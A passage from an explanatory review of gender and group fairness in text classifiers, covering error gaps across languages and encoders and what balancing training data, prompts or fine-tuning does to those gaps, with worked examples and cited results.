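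The same study used the multilingual hate-speech tweets, grouped by the author's gender. With multilingual BERT, the gender gap in true positive rates was 2.1 points in Italian, 3.6 in Spanish, 4.4 in English, 11.6 in Polish and 12.0 in Portuguese. Lin and colleagues had earlier trained multilingual BERT separately on each language and found a very different order for false positives, with the largest gap in Spanish (18.0 points) and the smallest in Polish (4.2). Which language looks least fair therefore depends on the kind of error counted, and probably also on chance, since Shao and colleagues' Portuguese test set has only 163 tweets.

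For author age, which languages had large gaps depended on the encoder. The Portuguese gap fell from 17.6 points with multilingual BERT to 2.1 with Llama 3, while the Polish gap rose from 8.8 to 17.2. The gaps measured with one encoder are therefore a poor predictor of the gaps with another, even on the same tweets.

### Language models that answer directly

Many people now classify text by asking a language model for the label. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tested four models this way on HateCheck, a collection of English test sentences for hate-speech classifiers. The test keeps a hateful sentence the same and changes only the group it attacks. Despite good overall agreement with the correct labels, three of the models missed hate against women more often than hate against the six other groups: Hy4 by 8.3 percentage points, DeepSeek by 4.4 and GLM by 1.6. These are differences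 in false negative rates between the groups attacked, not between groups of writers, and they cover only English.

Tests in several languages mostly measure stereotypes, and their results are mixed. *Probing Gender Bias in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) found stronger gender stereotypes in Persian than in English for all four models it tested. *EuroGEST* (Rowe, Klimaszewski and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 models in 30 European languages and found that the strongest stereotypes were the same across all of them, for example that women are beautiful and men are leaders.

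Kumar, by contrast, found weaker average stereotypes outside English in all 70 combinations of ten models and seven languages. This doesn't show that the models were fairer in those languages, because individual scores stayed as far from neutral after translation as before. An English test item's score had a correlation of 0.48 with its score after rewording, but only 0.23 with its score after translation. The models' preferences may therefore be just as strong in the other languages but follow a different pattern, so that more of them cancel out in the average, as opposite gaps do in a pooled error rate.

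The effect of language can also differ between models. In *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines*, Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) had six models rate the personality of a newly hired candidate, given only the candidate's sex. The difference between the average emotionality ratings for women and men was 1.49 standard deviations in English and 2.04 in Korean for Claude Opus 4.5, but 1.76 in English and 0.93 in Korean for GPT-5.2. For HyperCLOVA X, a Korean model, it stayed below 0.2 in all four languages tested. The task has no correct answer and so no error rate, but the results make it risky to assume that a model audited in English will treat women and men in Korean as it does in English.

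## What happens when training data are balanced by group

Developers can choose which texts a classifier trains on and how much weight each one gets, even though they can't choose the year or language of the texts it will later classify. One option is to balance the training data by gender. This did not reduce the gaps overall in Zhao and colleagues' cross-lingual experiments. In English experiments, balancing has often reduced them, but the size of the effect depends on the kind of balance and how the researchers produced it.

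### Downsampling, upsampling and reweighting

Suppose a training set contains 1,000 biographies of nurses and surgeons, 600 of women and 400 of men. Each combination of gender and occupation is a cell. To balance the data, one can delete texts from the larger cells (downsampling), repeat texts from the smaller ones (upsampling) or multiply each text's loss by a weight (reweighting). In ordinary training, every weight is 1.

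The formulas for the weights follow from the training objectives that Han and colleagues compare in *Balancing out Bias*:

marginal balance: weight = n / (G × n(g))

conditional balance: weight = n(y) / (G × n(y,g))

joint balance: weight = n / (C × G × n(y,g))

Here n is the number of texts, G the number of groups and C the number of labels. n(g) counts the texts from group g, n(y) those with label y, and n(y,g) those with both. The table gives the weight of each biography and, in brackets, the weighted total for the cell:

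| | Female nurses | Male nurses | Female surgeons | Male surgeons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 540 | 160 | 60 | 240 |
| Marginal balance | 0.83 (450) | 1.25 (200) | 0.83 (50) | 1.25 (300) |
| Conditional balance | 0.65 (350) | 2.19 (350) | 2.50 (150) | 0.63 (150) |
| Joint balance | 0.46 (250) | 1.56 (250) | 4.17 (250) | 1.04 (250) |

For joint balance, each female surgeon's biography gets a weight of 1,000 / (2 × 2 × 60), or 4.17, so the 60 of them together count as 250.

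Marginal balance gives every woman's biography the same weight, so nurses still outnumber surgeons nine to one among women. The correlation between gender and occupation falls only from 0.53 to 0.52. Women's share of surgeons drops from 20% to 14%, because men's biographies get more weight than women's in both occupations.

Downsampling this dataset leaves 800 biographies for marginal balance, 440 for conditional balance and 240 for joint balance. Upsampling increases it to 1,200, 1,560 and 2,160 respectively. When the dataset is upsampled to joint balance, each female surgeon's biography appears nine times. The copies add no information about how female surgeons' biographies vary, and a flexible classifier may memorise the 60 originals.

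Reweighting has the same effect on the average loss as upsampling, since a text with weight 4 counts as much as four copies. It keeps the dataset the same size but makes the average noisier, because a few texts now account for much of it. A standard formula from survey statistics estimates how many equally weighted texts would give the same precision. It divides the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of the squared weights. For joint balance the estimate is 553, so reweighting loses some precision, but much less than downsampling to 240 texts.

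The costs grow quickly with the number of labels. *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness* lists how many women and men there are in each of the 28 occupations among 257,478 training biographies from Bios. From these counts one can calculate what balancing would do:

| Kind of balance | Size after downsampling | Size after upsampling | Copies per text in the most repeated cell |
|---|---|---|---|
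| Marginal | 237,396 | 277,560 | 1.2 |
| Conditional | 192,158 | 322,798 | 13 (male dietitians) |
| Joint | 4,928 | 2,359,280 | 479 (female rappers) |

Joint downsampling cuts all 56 cells to the size of the smallest, which contains 88 female rappers. When Han and colleagues downsampled Bios, they kept about 237,000 biographies for marginal balance and 5,000 for joint balance, as in the table. For conditional balance they kept only 37,000, whereas the table gives 192,000.

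The difference probably comes from keeping the occupations in their original proportions. Only 183 of the 2,567 dietitians are men, so a balanced set can include at most 366 dietitians, or 14.3% of them. To keep the proportions, every other occupation must also shrink to 14.3% of its original size, which leaves 36,700 biographies. The small number of male dietitians therefore excludes over 150,000 biographies that would otherwise be usable.

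### Balancing within each label

Han and colleagues aim for equal opportunity, which requires equal true positive rates across groups. In ordinary training on the invented dataset, the male surgeons contribute four times as much to the loss as the female surgeons, so a classifier reduces the loss more by classifying the men correctly. Conditional balance, unlike marginal balance, makes male and female surgeons count equally.

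Their justification is that the average loss on a group's positive texts estimates that group's true positive rate on a logarithmic scale. This is only approximately true. If a classifier gives every female surgeon a 60% probability of being a surgeon, it classifies all of them correctly, with an average loss of 0.51. If it gives 80% of the male surgeons a probability of 99% and the rest 40%, it misses a fifth of the men, but its average loss on them is only 0.19. Equal weights also allow the two groups' losses to differ, because they only ensure that an equal reduction in either one lowers the total loss by the same amount.

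On Bios, Han and colleagues compared all three kinds of balance. GAP, the combined gap in true positive rates, is in percentage points:

| Training data | Biographies | Accuracy | GAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 257,000 | 82.3% | 16.0 |
| Marginal balance, reweighted | 257,000 | 82.3% | 15.6 |
| Marginal balance, downsampled | 237,000 | 82.1% | 15.9 |
| Conditional balance, reweighted | 257,000 | 75.7% | 13.9 |
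| Conditional balance, downsampled | 37,000 | 79.4% | 9.7 |
| Joint balance, reweighted | 257,000 | 74.7% | 7.4 |
| Joint balance, downsampled | 5,000 | 66.1% | 10.9 |

Marginal balance made practically no difference. It improved GAP by less than 0.5 points, the standard deviation between training runs of the untreated classifier. But women already make up 46% of the biographies, so there was little to balance. The result doesn't show whether balancing would help in datasets where one gender wrote 90% of the texts.

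Conditional and joint balance both reduced the gap and lowered accuracy. Some loss of accuracy is expected because the test biographies keep the natural correlation between gender and occupation, so a classifier that uses gender as a hint is right more often on them.

Conditional reweighting had lower accuracy and a larger gap than conditional downsampling, which is odd because the two methods have the same objective and reweighting uses seven times as many biographies. The training settings may be responsible. The researchers tuned them for each method, looking for the smallest gap among classifiers above a minimum accuracy. Their published learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the classifier, was about 30 times smaller for reweighting than for downsampling. The differences between rows therefore don't come from balance alone.

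The two studies' results on Moji also suggest that the effect of balancing depends on training settings. Moji's training tweets are already equally divided between the two dialects and between happy and sad, so reweighting can only help by balancing the dialects within each label. In *Balancing out Bias*, reweighting reduced the GAP from 31.0 to 21.5 points. In *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness*, which used the same tweets and encoder but a much larger learning rate for the untreated classifier, reweighting reduced it from 39.2 to 13.8 points.

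Accuracy rose in both studies, from 72.5% to 76.0% in the second, because the Moji test set has no correlation between dialect and sentiment for the untreated classifier to use. Whether balancing lowers accuracy thus depends largely on the test data. Balancing usually lowers accuracy when the target data have the same correlation as the source data, but it can improve both accuracy and fairness when the correlation is absent.

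### A classifier that takes the author's group as input

Women and men may use the same word differently, and a classifier that treats all texts alike can't adjust for this. Han and colleagues therefore built a "gated" model that takes the author's group as an input. It runs each text through a shared encoder and a separate encoder for the author's group, then makes its prediction from both outputs.

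| Training | Moji accuracy | Moji GAP | Bios accuracy | Bios GAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 71.6% | 31.0 | 82.3% | 16.0 |
| Gated, no balancing | 64.8% | 65.2 | 82.4% | 19.2 |
| Downsampled | 71.9% | 23.2 | 79.4% | 9.7 |
| Gated, downsampled | 72.5% | 16.3 | 79.4% | 9.2 |
| Reweighted | 74.0% | 21.5 | 74.7% | 7.4 |
| Gated, reweighted | 74.9% | 13.8 | 74.9% | 7.1 |

Without balancing, the gated model was much less fair than the untreated classifier, with a GAP of 65 points on Moji. Eighty per cent of the training tweets in African American English were happy, and the model received the dialect as an input instead of having to infer it from the words. As a result, it came fairly close to predicting the sentiment from the dialect alone.

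Once the data are balanced within each label, the group no longer predicts the label. The group input can then help the model only by helping it interpret the text, and on Moji it reduced the GAP by a further seven or eight points. Size alone doesn't explain this reduction, because an ordinary model with even more adjustable parameters than the gated model had a GAP of 20.9 after the same balancing.

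On Bios, the extra encoders added almost nothing, perhaps because a biography already shows the person's gender more clearly than a tweet shows dialect.

The gated model requires the author's group as an input for every prediction, and most websites don't have this information. Han and colleagues also tried averaging the outputs of the group encoders, which removes this requirement. When they did this to the gated model trained without balancing, the Bios gap fell from 19.2 to 11.6 points and accuracy fell from 82.4% to 80.8%. This result compares well with balancing, but on Moji the gap was still 30.2 points.

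When the groups were known, they could also choose how much of each encoder to use. For Moji, they selected settings that processed one group's tweets almost entirely with the other group's encoder, and the gap shrank to 7.1 points. They selected these settings on a development set that, like the test set, had equal numbers in all four cells. Someone who doesn't know the composition of the target data couldn't tune the model this way.

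### From natural data through balance to reversed correlation

A comparison of balanced with unbalanced data shows only two points on a scale. *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness* comes closest to a controlled experiment on composition, because it varies the training data step by step and keeps the test set fixed. A single number, α, sets the share of each combination of label y and group g:

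P′(y,g) = (1 − α) × P(y,g) + α × Q(y,g)

P is the natural distribution and Q is a balanced one. At α = 0 the training data have their natural composition, at α = 1 they are balanced, and at α = 2 the correlation is reversed. If 90% of nurses in P are women and Q is conditionally balanced, women make up 50% of nurses at α = 1 and 10% at α = 2. The researchers report fairness as 1 − GAP, with GAP as a fraction, so a fairness of 0.90 means a GAP of 10 points.

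For Moji they set the shares directly. There were four experiments, and the overall share of tweets in African American English (AAE), which the last column gives, follows from the other two:

| What the experiment varied | Happy tweets | AAE among happy tweets | AAE among all tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, with equal labels | 50% | 20% to 80% | 50% |
| Labels, without correlation | 20% to 80% | 50% | 50% |
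| Correlation, with unequal labels | 90% | 10% to 90% | 18% to 82% |
| Labels, with strong correlation | 10% to 90% | 90% | 18% to 82% |

When label and group were uncorrelated, the label proportions had little effect on fairness. Fairness scores ranged from about 0.82 to 0.90 for all the classifiers, including the untreated one, although accuracy changed considerably for most of them. Removing the correlation still left gaps of between 10 and 18 points.

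The correlation had a much stronger effect on the untreated classifier. With the usual 80/20 split, its fairness was only 0.61, and both its fairness and accuracy varied greatly as the split changed. Classifiers trained with downsampling or reweighting were about equally fair whatever the original split, as one would expect, since balancing produces similar training data each time. When 90% of the tweets were happy, reweighting was more accurate than downsampling, probably because it also made happy and sad tweets count equally, as they do in the test set. Downsampling kept the labels in their original proportions.

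The untreated classifier was fairer when 40% of the happy tweets and 60% of the sad ones were in AAE than when the data were exactly balanced. This mild correlation, in the reverse of the usual direction, seems to have offset some other source of unequal errors. The best split for another dataset could lie on the other side of 50%, so this is no reason to aim for 40/60 in general.

On Bios, with joint balance as the target, the untreated classifier became fairer as α rose from 0 to 1 and much less fair as α rose from 1 to 2. Overall accuracy did not improve between 0 and 1, and it fell sharply above 1. Part of the fall probably comes from the formula used to set each cell's share of the training data. Each of the 56 cells has a target share of 1.8%, but male professors alone make up 16% of the natural data, so at α = 2 the formula gives them a negative share (2 × 1.8% − 16%). The researchers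 replaced negative shares with zero. Professors of both genders therefore disappear from the training data once α exceeds about 1.15, although they make up 30% of the test set. As a result, settings near α = 2 test the effect of missing occupations as well as that of a reversed correlation.

Even the balanced training set (α = 1) required some upsampling. The manipulated Bios training sets had about 30,000 biographies, so the balanced set needed about 536 for each combination of occupation and gender, but only 88 biographies of female rappers were available.

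Downsampling had the opposite problem. With conditional balance as the target, it was the least accurate method on Bios and failed completely on a small set of 2,883 Facebook posts, where the task was to predict a numerical rating of how emotionally aroused each post was. The researchers divided the ratings into four ranges for each of two genders, and some of the resulting eight cells were very small. After downsampling, the correlation between predicted and true ratings was zero, compared with 0.63 for the untreated model.

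Cells also shrink when data are balanced on more than one characteristic. Adding two binary attributes to gender in Bios would raise the number of cells from 56 to 224. Some would probably be empty, and downsampling to joint balance would then delete the entire dataset. *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness* warns that reweighting may not suit such data either.

### Changing the size of the groups

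These experiments mainly vary the correlation between label and group. They barely test marginal balance alone, which would require changing the number of women's texts without changing the mix of labels among women or among men. In the first two Moji experiments, each dialect always contributed half the tweets. In the other two, the dialects' shares changed, but the correlation or the labels always changed too. In the conditional version of the Bios experiment, women's overall share moved only from 46% to 54%.

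The Facebook posts, where the attribute is the author's gender, give a little more evidence. Women wrote 49% of the posts, so the data were already close to marginally balanced. In another task on the same posts, predicting how positive they were, the correlation between predicted and true ratings still differed by 14.8 points between women and men. After reweighting by gender and rating, the difference was 15.3 points. Balancing by gender alone was evidently not enough to remove the difference, and for this small dataset neither was balancing the ratings as well.

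Results from mental health research are more encouraging. *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media* (2021) found that datasets for detecting depression did not represent the population, and that some left out entire combinations of gender and race. In its experiments, balancing the data and changing their size reduced the disparities between groups. The texts were grouped by who wrote them, which is closer to what developers usually mean by balancing.

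Group size has a more predictable effect if training enforces demographic parity, as Lei, Gohari and Farnia (2024), in *On the Inductive Biases of Demographic Parity-based Fair Learning Algorithms*, prove. Suppose men wrote 80% of the texts, and 60% of men's texts and 20% of women's have the positive label. Demographic parity requires the same share of positive predictions, q, for both. Even with perfect information about every text, the classifier must then make some errors. The lowest possible error rate is

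0.8 × |q − 60%| + 0.2 × |q − 20%|

This is 8% if q is 60%, 20% if q is 40%, and 32% if q is 20%. The lowest value that satisfies the constraint comes from keeping the men's rate and applying it to the women. Whenever one group has more than half of the texts, the lowest value comes from applying that group's rate to both. If the groups are equal in size, every shared rate between 20% and 60% gives the same value, so neither group determines the result.

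If training permits a small violation of parity, ε, each group's predictions can differ from the majority's true label distribution by at most

(1/2 + 1/(4δ)) × ε

where the majority's share is 1/2 + δ. For a majority of 80% this is 1.3 times ε, so the predictions must stay close to the majority's distribution. For a majority of 51% it is 25.5 times ε, so the bound allows almost anything.

Lei and colleagues tested this on the Adult income data with 80% men and 20% women. An ordinary neural network predicted a low income for 92.3% of the women and 74.0% of the men. After training for demographic parity, the figure for women fell to 77.3%, while the figure for men rose slightly to 75.0%. Overall accuracy fell by only 1.9 points, so someone looking at accuracy alone might not notice the change in predictions.

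They also simulated four organisations that train a classifier together. Three had mostly men's records, and the fourth had 80% women's. With demographic parity enforced, the joint classifier was 74.8% accurate for the fourth organisation, compared with 79.0% for a fair classifier that organisation trained only on its own records.

Their remedy is to train for the worst case over a range of group proportions instead of for the observed ones. This moved the share of low-income predictions to 84.6% for women and 83.4% for men, between the two original rates, and raised the fourth organisation's accuracy to 79.3%. The experiments use tables and photographs, not text, and the theory does not apply to equalized odds. But the work shows that marginal balance can matter for a classifier trained to satisfy demographic parity, even if it hardly affects one trained in the ordinary way.

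Balancing also requires knowing which group each text comes from, and most text collections don't record this. *Fair Machine Learning under Limited Demographically Labeled Data* (2021) found, on tabular data, that methods that don't use group labels tend to leave large gaps between groups. A small number of labels may be enough to do better. In *Fairness through partial awareness*, a 2024 poster at a workshop of the ICML machine-learning conference, Lee, Hong and Morgenstern report a 40% gain in accuracy for the worst-off group after collecting new samples with known demographics, equal to only 0.1% of the full dataset. That would be about 257 biographies for a training set the size of Bios, but only two tweets for the Portuguese hate-speech corpus, which has 1,852, so the percentage can't be a general rule. The gain also applies to models large enough to fit their training data very closely,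 which can adapt to a few additional examples more easily than simple models can.

### Fine-tuning data for large language models

Developers can adapt a large language model to a classification task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on labelled examples. These examples can also be balanced by group. The recent experiments described below test related questions, but none of them balances real texts by their authors' gender and then compares the model's errors for women and men.

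*LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B on tabular data, with and without first altering the data to make them fairer. The alterations reduced the gaps between groups in positive predictions and error rates by 39% to 45% compared with ordinary fine-tuning. This shows that the composition of fine-tuning data matters for large models, but it does not show how much plain balancing would achieve, because the methods do more than equalise the number of examples per group.

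A language model can also write new texts for the smaller group, to use in place of exact copies. In *LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation (LGSA) for Mitigating Bias in AI Systems* (2025), this reduced the accuracy gap between men and women from 7.2 to 1.9 points. Accuracy rose from 91.3% to 100% for women and fell from 98.6% to 98.1% for men, so the remaining gap favoured women. Perfect accuracy suggests that the test set was very easy or small, and the method might help much less on tasks where classifiers make more errors.

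*Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) shows why such experiments should also test models fine-tuned on the unmodified text. The researchers fine-tuned language models on text they had balanced by gender, partly by swapping gendered words. These models did better than the original ones on several tests of bias. But models fine-tuned on the unmodified text sometimes did better still, and on one test the best fine-tuned model was one of these. Some of the apparent benefit of balancing therefore came from the additional training. The tests measure stereotypes in the models' answers, which need not correspond to gaps in classification errors.

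### Balanced examples in a prompt

Users who can't fine-tune a model can put labelled examples in the prompt. Aguirre, Sasse and colleagues (2023), in *Selecting Shots for Demographic Fairness in Few-Shot Learning with Large Language Models*, tested whether balancing these examples makes the answers fairer. They gave 12 models either no examples or ten, and compared several ways of choosing the ten. For the balanced prompt, they drew five examples from each gender for the Bios dataset and balanced the groups similarly in the other datasets.

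The Bios test set had 500 women and 500 men from each of eight occupations. Twitter Sentiment consisted of the same kind of happy and sad tweets as Moji. In HateXplain, the posts are either toxic or normal, and the groups are the racial groups that annotators linked to each post. The table gives the largest gap in true positive rates between groups, averaged over the models, with the average macro-F1 in brackets:

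| Examples in the prompt | Bios | Twitter Sentiment | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 (38.8) | 3.4 (39.6) | 13.4 (45.8) |
| Ten at random | 11.8 (66.0) | 2.9 (42.9) | 21.1 (49.6) |
| Ten, balanced by group | 10.4 (64.4) | 3.2 (43.0) | 17.8 (50.6) |
| Ten from the same group as the test text | 10.8 (65.8) | 5.4 (43.2) | 20.0 (49.2) |
| Ten most similar to the test text | 9.2 (62.3) | 2.3 (50.9) | 22.5 (52.1) |

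Balanced examples gave a slightly smaller gap than random ones on Bios and a slightly larger one on Twitter Sentiment. The improvement of 3.3 points on HateXplain is larger but doubtful, because the gap shrank for six models and grew for the other six, and Alpaca-7B alone accounts for about two thirds of the average improvement. Prompts without any examples had the smallest gaps on Bios and HateXplain, but mostly because the models classified poorly for everyone.

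Five biographies of women and five of men balance gender overall, but not within each occupation. The eight occupations and two genders make 16 combinations, so ten examples can't cover them all. The researchers also used one set of balanced examples for all test texts, so the results depend heavily on which examples were drawn. The models are from 2023 or earlier, and current ones may respond differently.

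Experiments with tabular data suggest that the labels of the examples in a prompt matter, as well as their groups. In *Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning* (2024), giving the two groups different proportions of positive examples reduced the difference in their rates of positive predictions when the examples resembled the case to be classified, but there was no clear trend with random examples. *Strategic Demonstration Selection for Improved Fairness in LLM In-Context Learning* (2024) found that GPT-3.5 classified incomes more fairly when the prompt included more examples from the minority group than from the majority group.

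## Why balanced data can still give unequal errors

Balancing changes how many texts each group contributes for each label, but not the texts themselves. If women's unfavourable reviews differ from men's, they still differ after balancing, and one kind may be harder to classify than the other. This may partly explain why gaps remained on Moji even when dialect and sentiment were uncorrelated.

### Texts that are harder to classify

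*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) splits each group's error into noise, bias and variance. Noise is the error that even the best possible classifier would make, because the text doesn't settle the label. For example, one customer may write "It was what I expected" in a two-star review and another in a four-star one. Bias is the extra error a classifier makes because it is too simple to represent the right rule, however much data it gets. Variance is the error that comes from which texts happened to be in the training set, and it shrinks as the set grows.

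Collecting more texts from the smaller group mainly reduces that group's variance. Chen and colleagues describe the effect with a curve for each group:

error = α × n^(−β) + δ

Here n is the number of training texts from the group, α and β determine how quickly the error falls, and δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. Suppose α is 2 and β is 0.5 for both women and men, but δ is 10% for women and 5% for men:

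| Training texts | Women's error | Men's error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 by women, 400 by men | 30% | 15% | 15 points |
| 100 by each (downsampled) | 30% | 25% | 5 points |
| 400 by each (more women's texts collected) | 20% | 15% | 5 points |
| 10,000 by each | 12% | 7% | 5 points |

Both ways of balancing remove ten points of the gap, but downsampling does so only by making the classifier worse for men. Neither can remove the remaining five. Chen and colleagues prove that if noise differs between groups, no classifier can have equal expected errors unless it gets more information about each case or does worse than the best possible classifier.

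On the Adult income data, the gap in false negative rates between women and men fell by 40% when the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. The fitted curves predicted that gaps of about 4 points in false negative rates and 8 points in false positive rates would remain with unlimited data.

The same researchers also used hospital notes to predict whether intensive care patients would die. White patients made up 70.8% of the data and Hispanic patients 3.4%, yet the classifier had the lowest error for Hispanic patients. For book reviews, however, the researchers suggest that adding more reviews of authors of the less represented gender could eliminate the error gap.

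Bias can differ between groups when the same word means different things in each group. *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media* tested classifiers that predict from tweets whether a user has depression. Words such as "I" are usually more common in the tweets of depressed people. This pattern did not hold for men of colour in either of the paper's two datasets, or for women of colour in the smaller one. The classifiers were logistic regressions, which give each word the same weight for everyone.

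The F1 scores for the larger dataset show how little balancing helped the group with the worst results:

| | All data | Equal numbers from each group |
|---|---|---|
| White women | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Women of colour | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| White men | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Men of colour | 0.45 | 0.48 |

The gap between the highest and lowest scores shrank from 0.46 to 0.34, but mostly because scores fell for every group except men of colour, whose small rise is within the margin of error. The exact figures are uncertain because few users in the data were people of colour and software inferred everyone's gender and race from their tweets.

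### A third factor that links label and group

In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) gave an early demonstration with photographs. Their classifiers recognised objects in one collection, COCO, and actions such as cooking in another, imSitu. They balanced the training images so that each object or action appeared about equally often with women and men, then trained a second program to guess the person's gender from the classifiers' outputs alone.

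Some of this guessing would succeed even with a perfect classifier if the true labels correlate with gender. Wang and colleagues therefore also had a program guess gender from the true labels, after randomly corrupting them until they were as inaccurate as the classifier's predictions. They call the difference between the two success rates "bias amplification":

| Training images | Guessed from classifier's outputs | Guessed from corrupted labels | Amplification |
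|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, original (22,826) | 70.5% | 60.5% | 9.9 points |
| COCO, balanced (6,156) | 63.2% | 52.9% | 10.4 points |
| imSitu, original (24,301) | 76.9% | 56.5% | 20.5 points |
| imSitu, balanced (14,684) | 74.8% | 53.2% | 21.6 points |

Balancing made gender somewhat harder to guess from the outputs, but it didn't reduce the amplification. Wang and colleagues suggest that the classifiers used things in the images that nobody had labelled. If children often appear in cooking scenes, a classifier can learn to associate children with cooking. Since children appear more often with women than with men, it will then predict cooking too often for women.

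The same thing can happen with text. Suppose a training set has 100 biographies for each combination of gender and occupation, and the word "children" appears in this many of them:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 60 | 40 |
| Surgeons | 30 | 10 |

Gender and occupation are uncorrelated, but the word still helps predict occupation because it appears in half of the nurses' biographies and only a fifth of the surgeons'. A classifier that predicted "nurse" whenever the word appeared would correctly label 60% of the female nurses and 40% of the male ones. It would also mislabel 30% of the female surgeons as nurses, compared with 10% of the male ones. Both gaps are 20 points, even though the data are jointly balanced by gender and occupation.

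Wang and colleagues measured how much the classifier's outputs reveal about gender, not whether errors were equal. Their measure may also somewhat overstate the amplification, because the program that predicted gender from the classifier's outputs received detailed scores, while the one that predicted it from the true labels received only a yes or no for each label. This difference affects the original and balanced data alike, so it probably doesn't explain why balancing failed to help.

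### Words that carry both label and group

Suppose the word "lovely" appears in every favourable review and in every review by a woman. With 100 reviews for each combination of gender and rating, the word appears in 300 reviews, of which 200 are favourable. A classifier that labels a review favourable only if it contains "lovely" is right for 300 of the 400 reviews, but all 100 errors are unfavourable reviews by women.

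Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, call such signals entangled and give an example of the same form. Balancing can't separate the word's two meanings, because the word appears in the women's unfavourable reviews however those reviews are weighted. In real reviews, other words would help the classifier, so the gap would usually be smaller.

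### Causal graphs and the balanced distribution

Schrouff and colleagues use causal graphs to work out when balancing succeeds. A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. For example, if customers choose a rating and then write a review to justify it, an arrow runs from the rating to the words. If readers vote on whether a review is helpful, the arrow runs from the words to the vote.

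Two variables can also be correlated because they share a cause. For example, the website a review comes from may affect both the likely gender of its author and the likely rating. The graph then has arrows from website to gender and from website to rating, but none between gender and rating. If there is no record of which website each review came from, the website is a hidden common cause.

The researchers divide the input, such as a text, into a part connected only with the label, a part connected only with the attribute, and a mixed part connected with both. The attribute can be gender or anything else that shouldn't influence the prediction. A classifier receives the whole input and has no direct way to separate the parts.

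They define the jointly balanced distribution Q of inputs x, labels y and attributes g as

Q(x,y,g) = P(x,y,g) × P(y) × P(g) / P(y,g)

where P is the original distribution. This gives extra weight to combinations of label and attribute that are rarer than they would be without a correlation. In the earlier example of 1,000 biographies, 70% were of nurses, 60% were of women, and 60 were of female surgeons. Without a correlation there would be 1,000 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 180 female surgeons, so each of the 60 gets a weight of 3.

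Under Q, women make up 60% of both nurses and surgeons, so gender and occupation are uncorrelated, but the four combinations of gender and occupation are not all the same size. "Jointly balanced" here therefore means only that gender and occupation are uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition than having four combinations of equal size. The two conditions coincide when both occupations and both genders are equally common.

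Schrouff and colleagues ask whether training on Q gives a classifier with the same average loss however strongly label and attribute correlate in the target data. They call this risk invariance. It is closely related to equalized odds, because the average loss is

Σ P(y) × P(g|y) × L(y,g)

summed over all labels and groups. A change in the correlation changes P(g|y). The sum stays the same for every possible P(g|y) only if, within each label, the loss L(y,g) is equal for all groups. If the loss is the error rate and there are two labels, this is equalized odds.

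They also ask whether the classifier is optimal, meaning that no other classifier would have a lower loss. These are their four example graphs and what they conclude about balancing:

| Graph | Arrows | Invariant? | Optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Label → label part; attribute → attribute part; hidden cause → label and attribute | Yes | Yes |
| Input causes label | Label part → label; otherwise as in the simple graph | Yes | No |
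| Third factor | As in the simple graph, plus another factor that affects the input and shares hidden causes with label and attribute | No | No |
| Entangled | Label → label part; label and attribute → mixed part; hidden cause → label and attribute | No | No |

Balancing provably gives an invariant and optimal classifier if two conditions hold. First, the label part of the input must be independent of the attribute within each label. Second, in the balanced data, the rest of the input must add no information about the label once the label part is known. The simple graph meets both conditions. The third factor and the mixed part break the second because they carry additional information about the label.

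### Experiments with digits and Amazon reviews

To test the graphs, Schrouff and colleagues built datasets with artificial attributes. For three of the graphs, the task was to recognise whether a handwritten digit was below five. In the simple version, the attribute was the colour of a strip at the top of the image, which was red for 95% of the low digits and 10% of the high ones. For the graph in which the input causes the label, a BERT model used the text of Amazon clothing reviews to predict whether readers had found them helpful. The attribute was a meaningless ending added to common words, as in "thexxxx" or "theyyyy".

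The table gives accuracy on data like the training data and on test data where label and attribute are uncorrelated. The last two columns also refer to the uncorrelated test data. The equalized-odds gap is the average of the gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates.

| Graph | Training data | Accuracy, like training | Accuracy, uncorrelated | Worst group's accuracy | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
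| Simple | Correlated | 0.937 | 0.717 | 0.380 | 0.539 |
| | Jointly balanced | 0.871 | 0.880 | 0.836 | 0.018 |
| Input causes label | Only labels balanced | 0.658 | 0.558 | 0.092 | 0.542 |
| | Jointly balanced | 0.574 | 0.583 | 0.399 | 0.060 |
| Third factor | Jointly balanced | 0.769 | 0.647 | 0.555 | 0.094 |
| Entangled | Jointly balanced | 0.903 | 0.672 | 0.000 | 0.554 |

In the simple case, balancing almost eliminated the gap and made the classifier much more accurate on uncorrelated data.

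On the Amazon reviews, balancing reduced the gap nearly as much, but accuracy on data like the training data fell from 0.658 to 0.574. Schrouff and colleagues attribute this drop to balancing. But the comparison is not quite fair, because the higher figure comes from data in which the artificial endings still helped predict the label. On uncorrelated data, the jointly balanced classifier was slightly more accurate (0.583 compared with 0.558). Their theorem doesn't cover this graph, so only the experiment supports the conclusion that balancing gives invariance here.

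The third factor was a green cross on the left or right of the image, which also correlated with the digits. Balancing the colours didn't remove that correlation. The resulting gap of 0.094 is modest. Accuracy suffered more, falling from 0.769 to 0.647 when the cross no longer predicted the digit.

In the entangled case, the strip was one colour if the digit was high or the attribute had a certain value, and the other colour otherwise. Even after balancing, the gap was 0.554, and the classifier got every image in the worst group wrong. Part of the gap may arise because the test images were not entangled, so they differed from the training images in more than the correlation. Only the Amazon experiment used text, and real authors' styles are more complex than a coloured strip or an added ending.

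### How balancing can spoil a later fairness penalty

If a gap remains after balancing, a developer might add a fairness penalty, a term in the loss that grows when predictions differ between groups. The penalty can backfire when the input causes the label.

Suppose two groups of authors, A and B, have each written 100 informative and 100 vague reviews. Readers marked this many as helpful:

| | Informative | Vague | Total helpful |
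|---|---|---|---|
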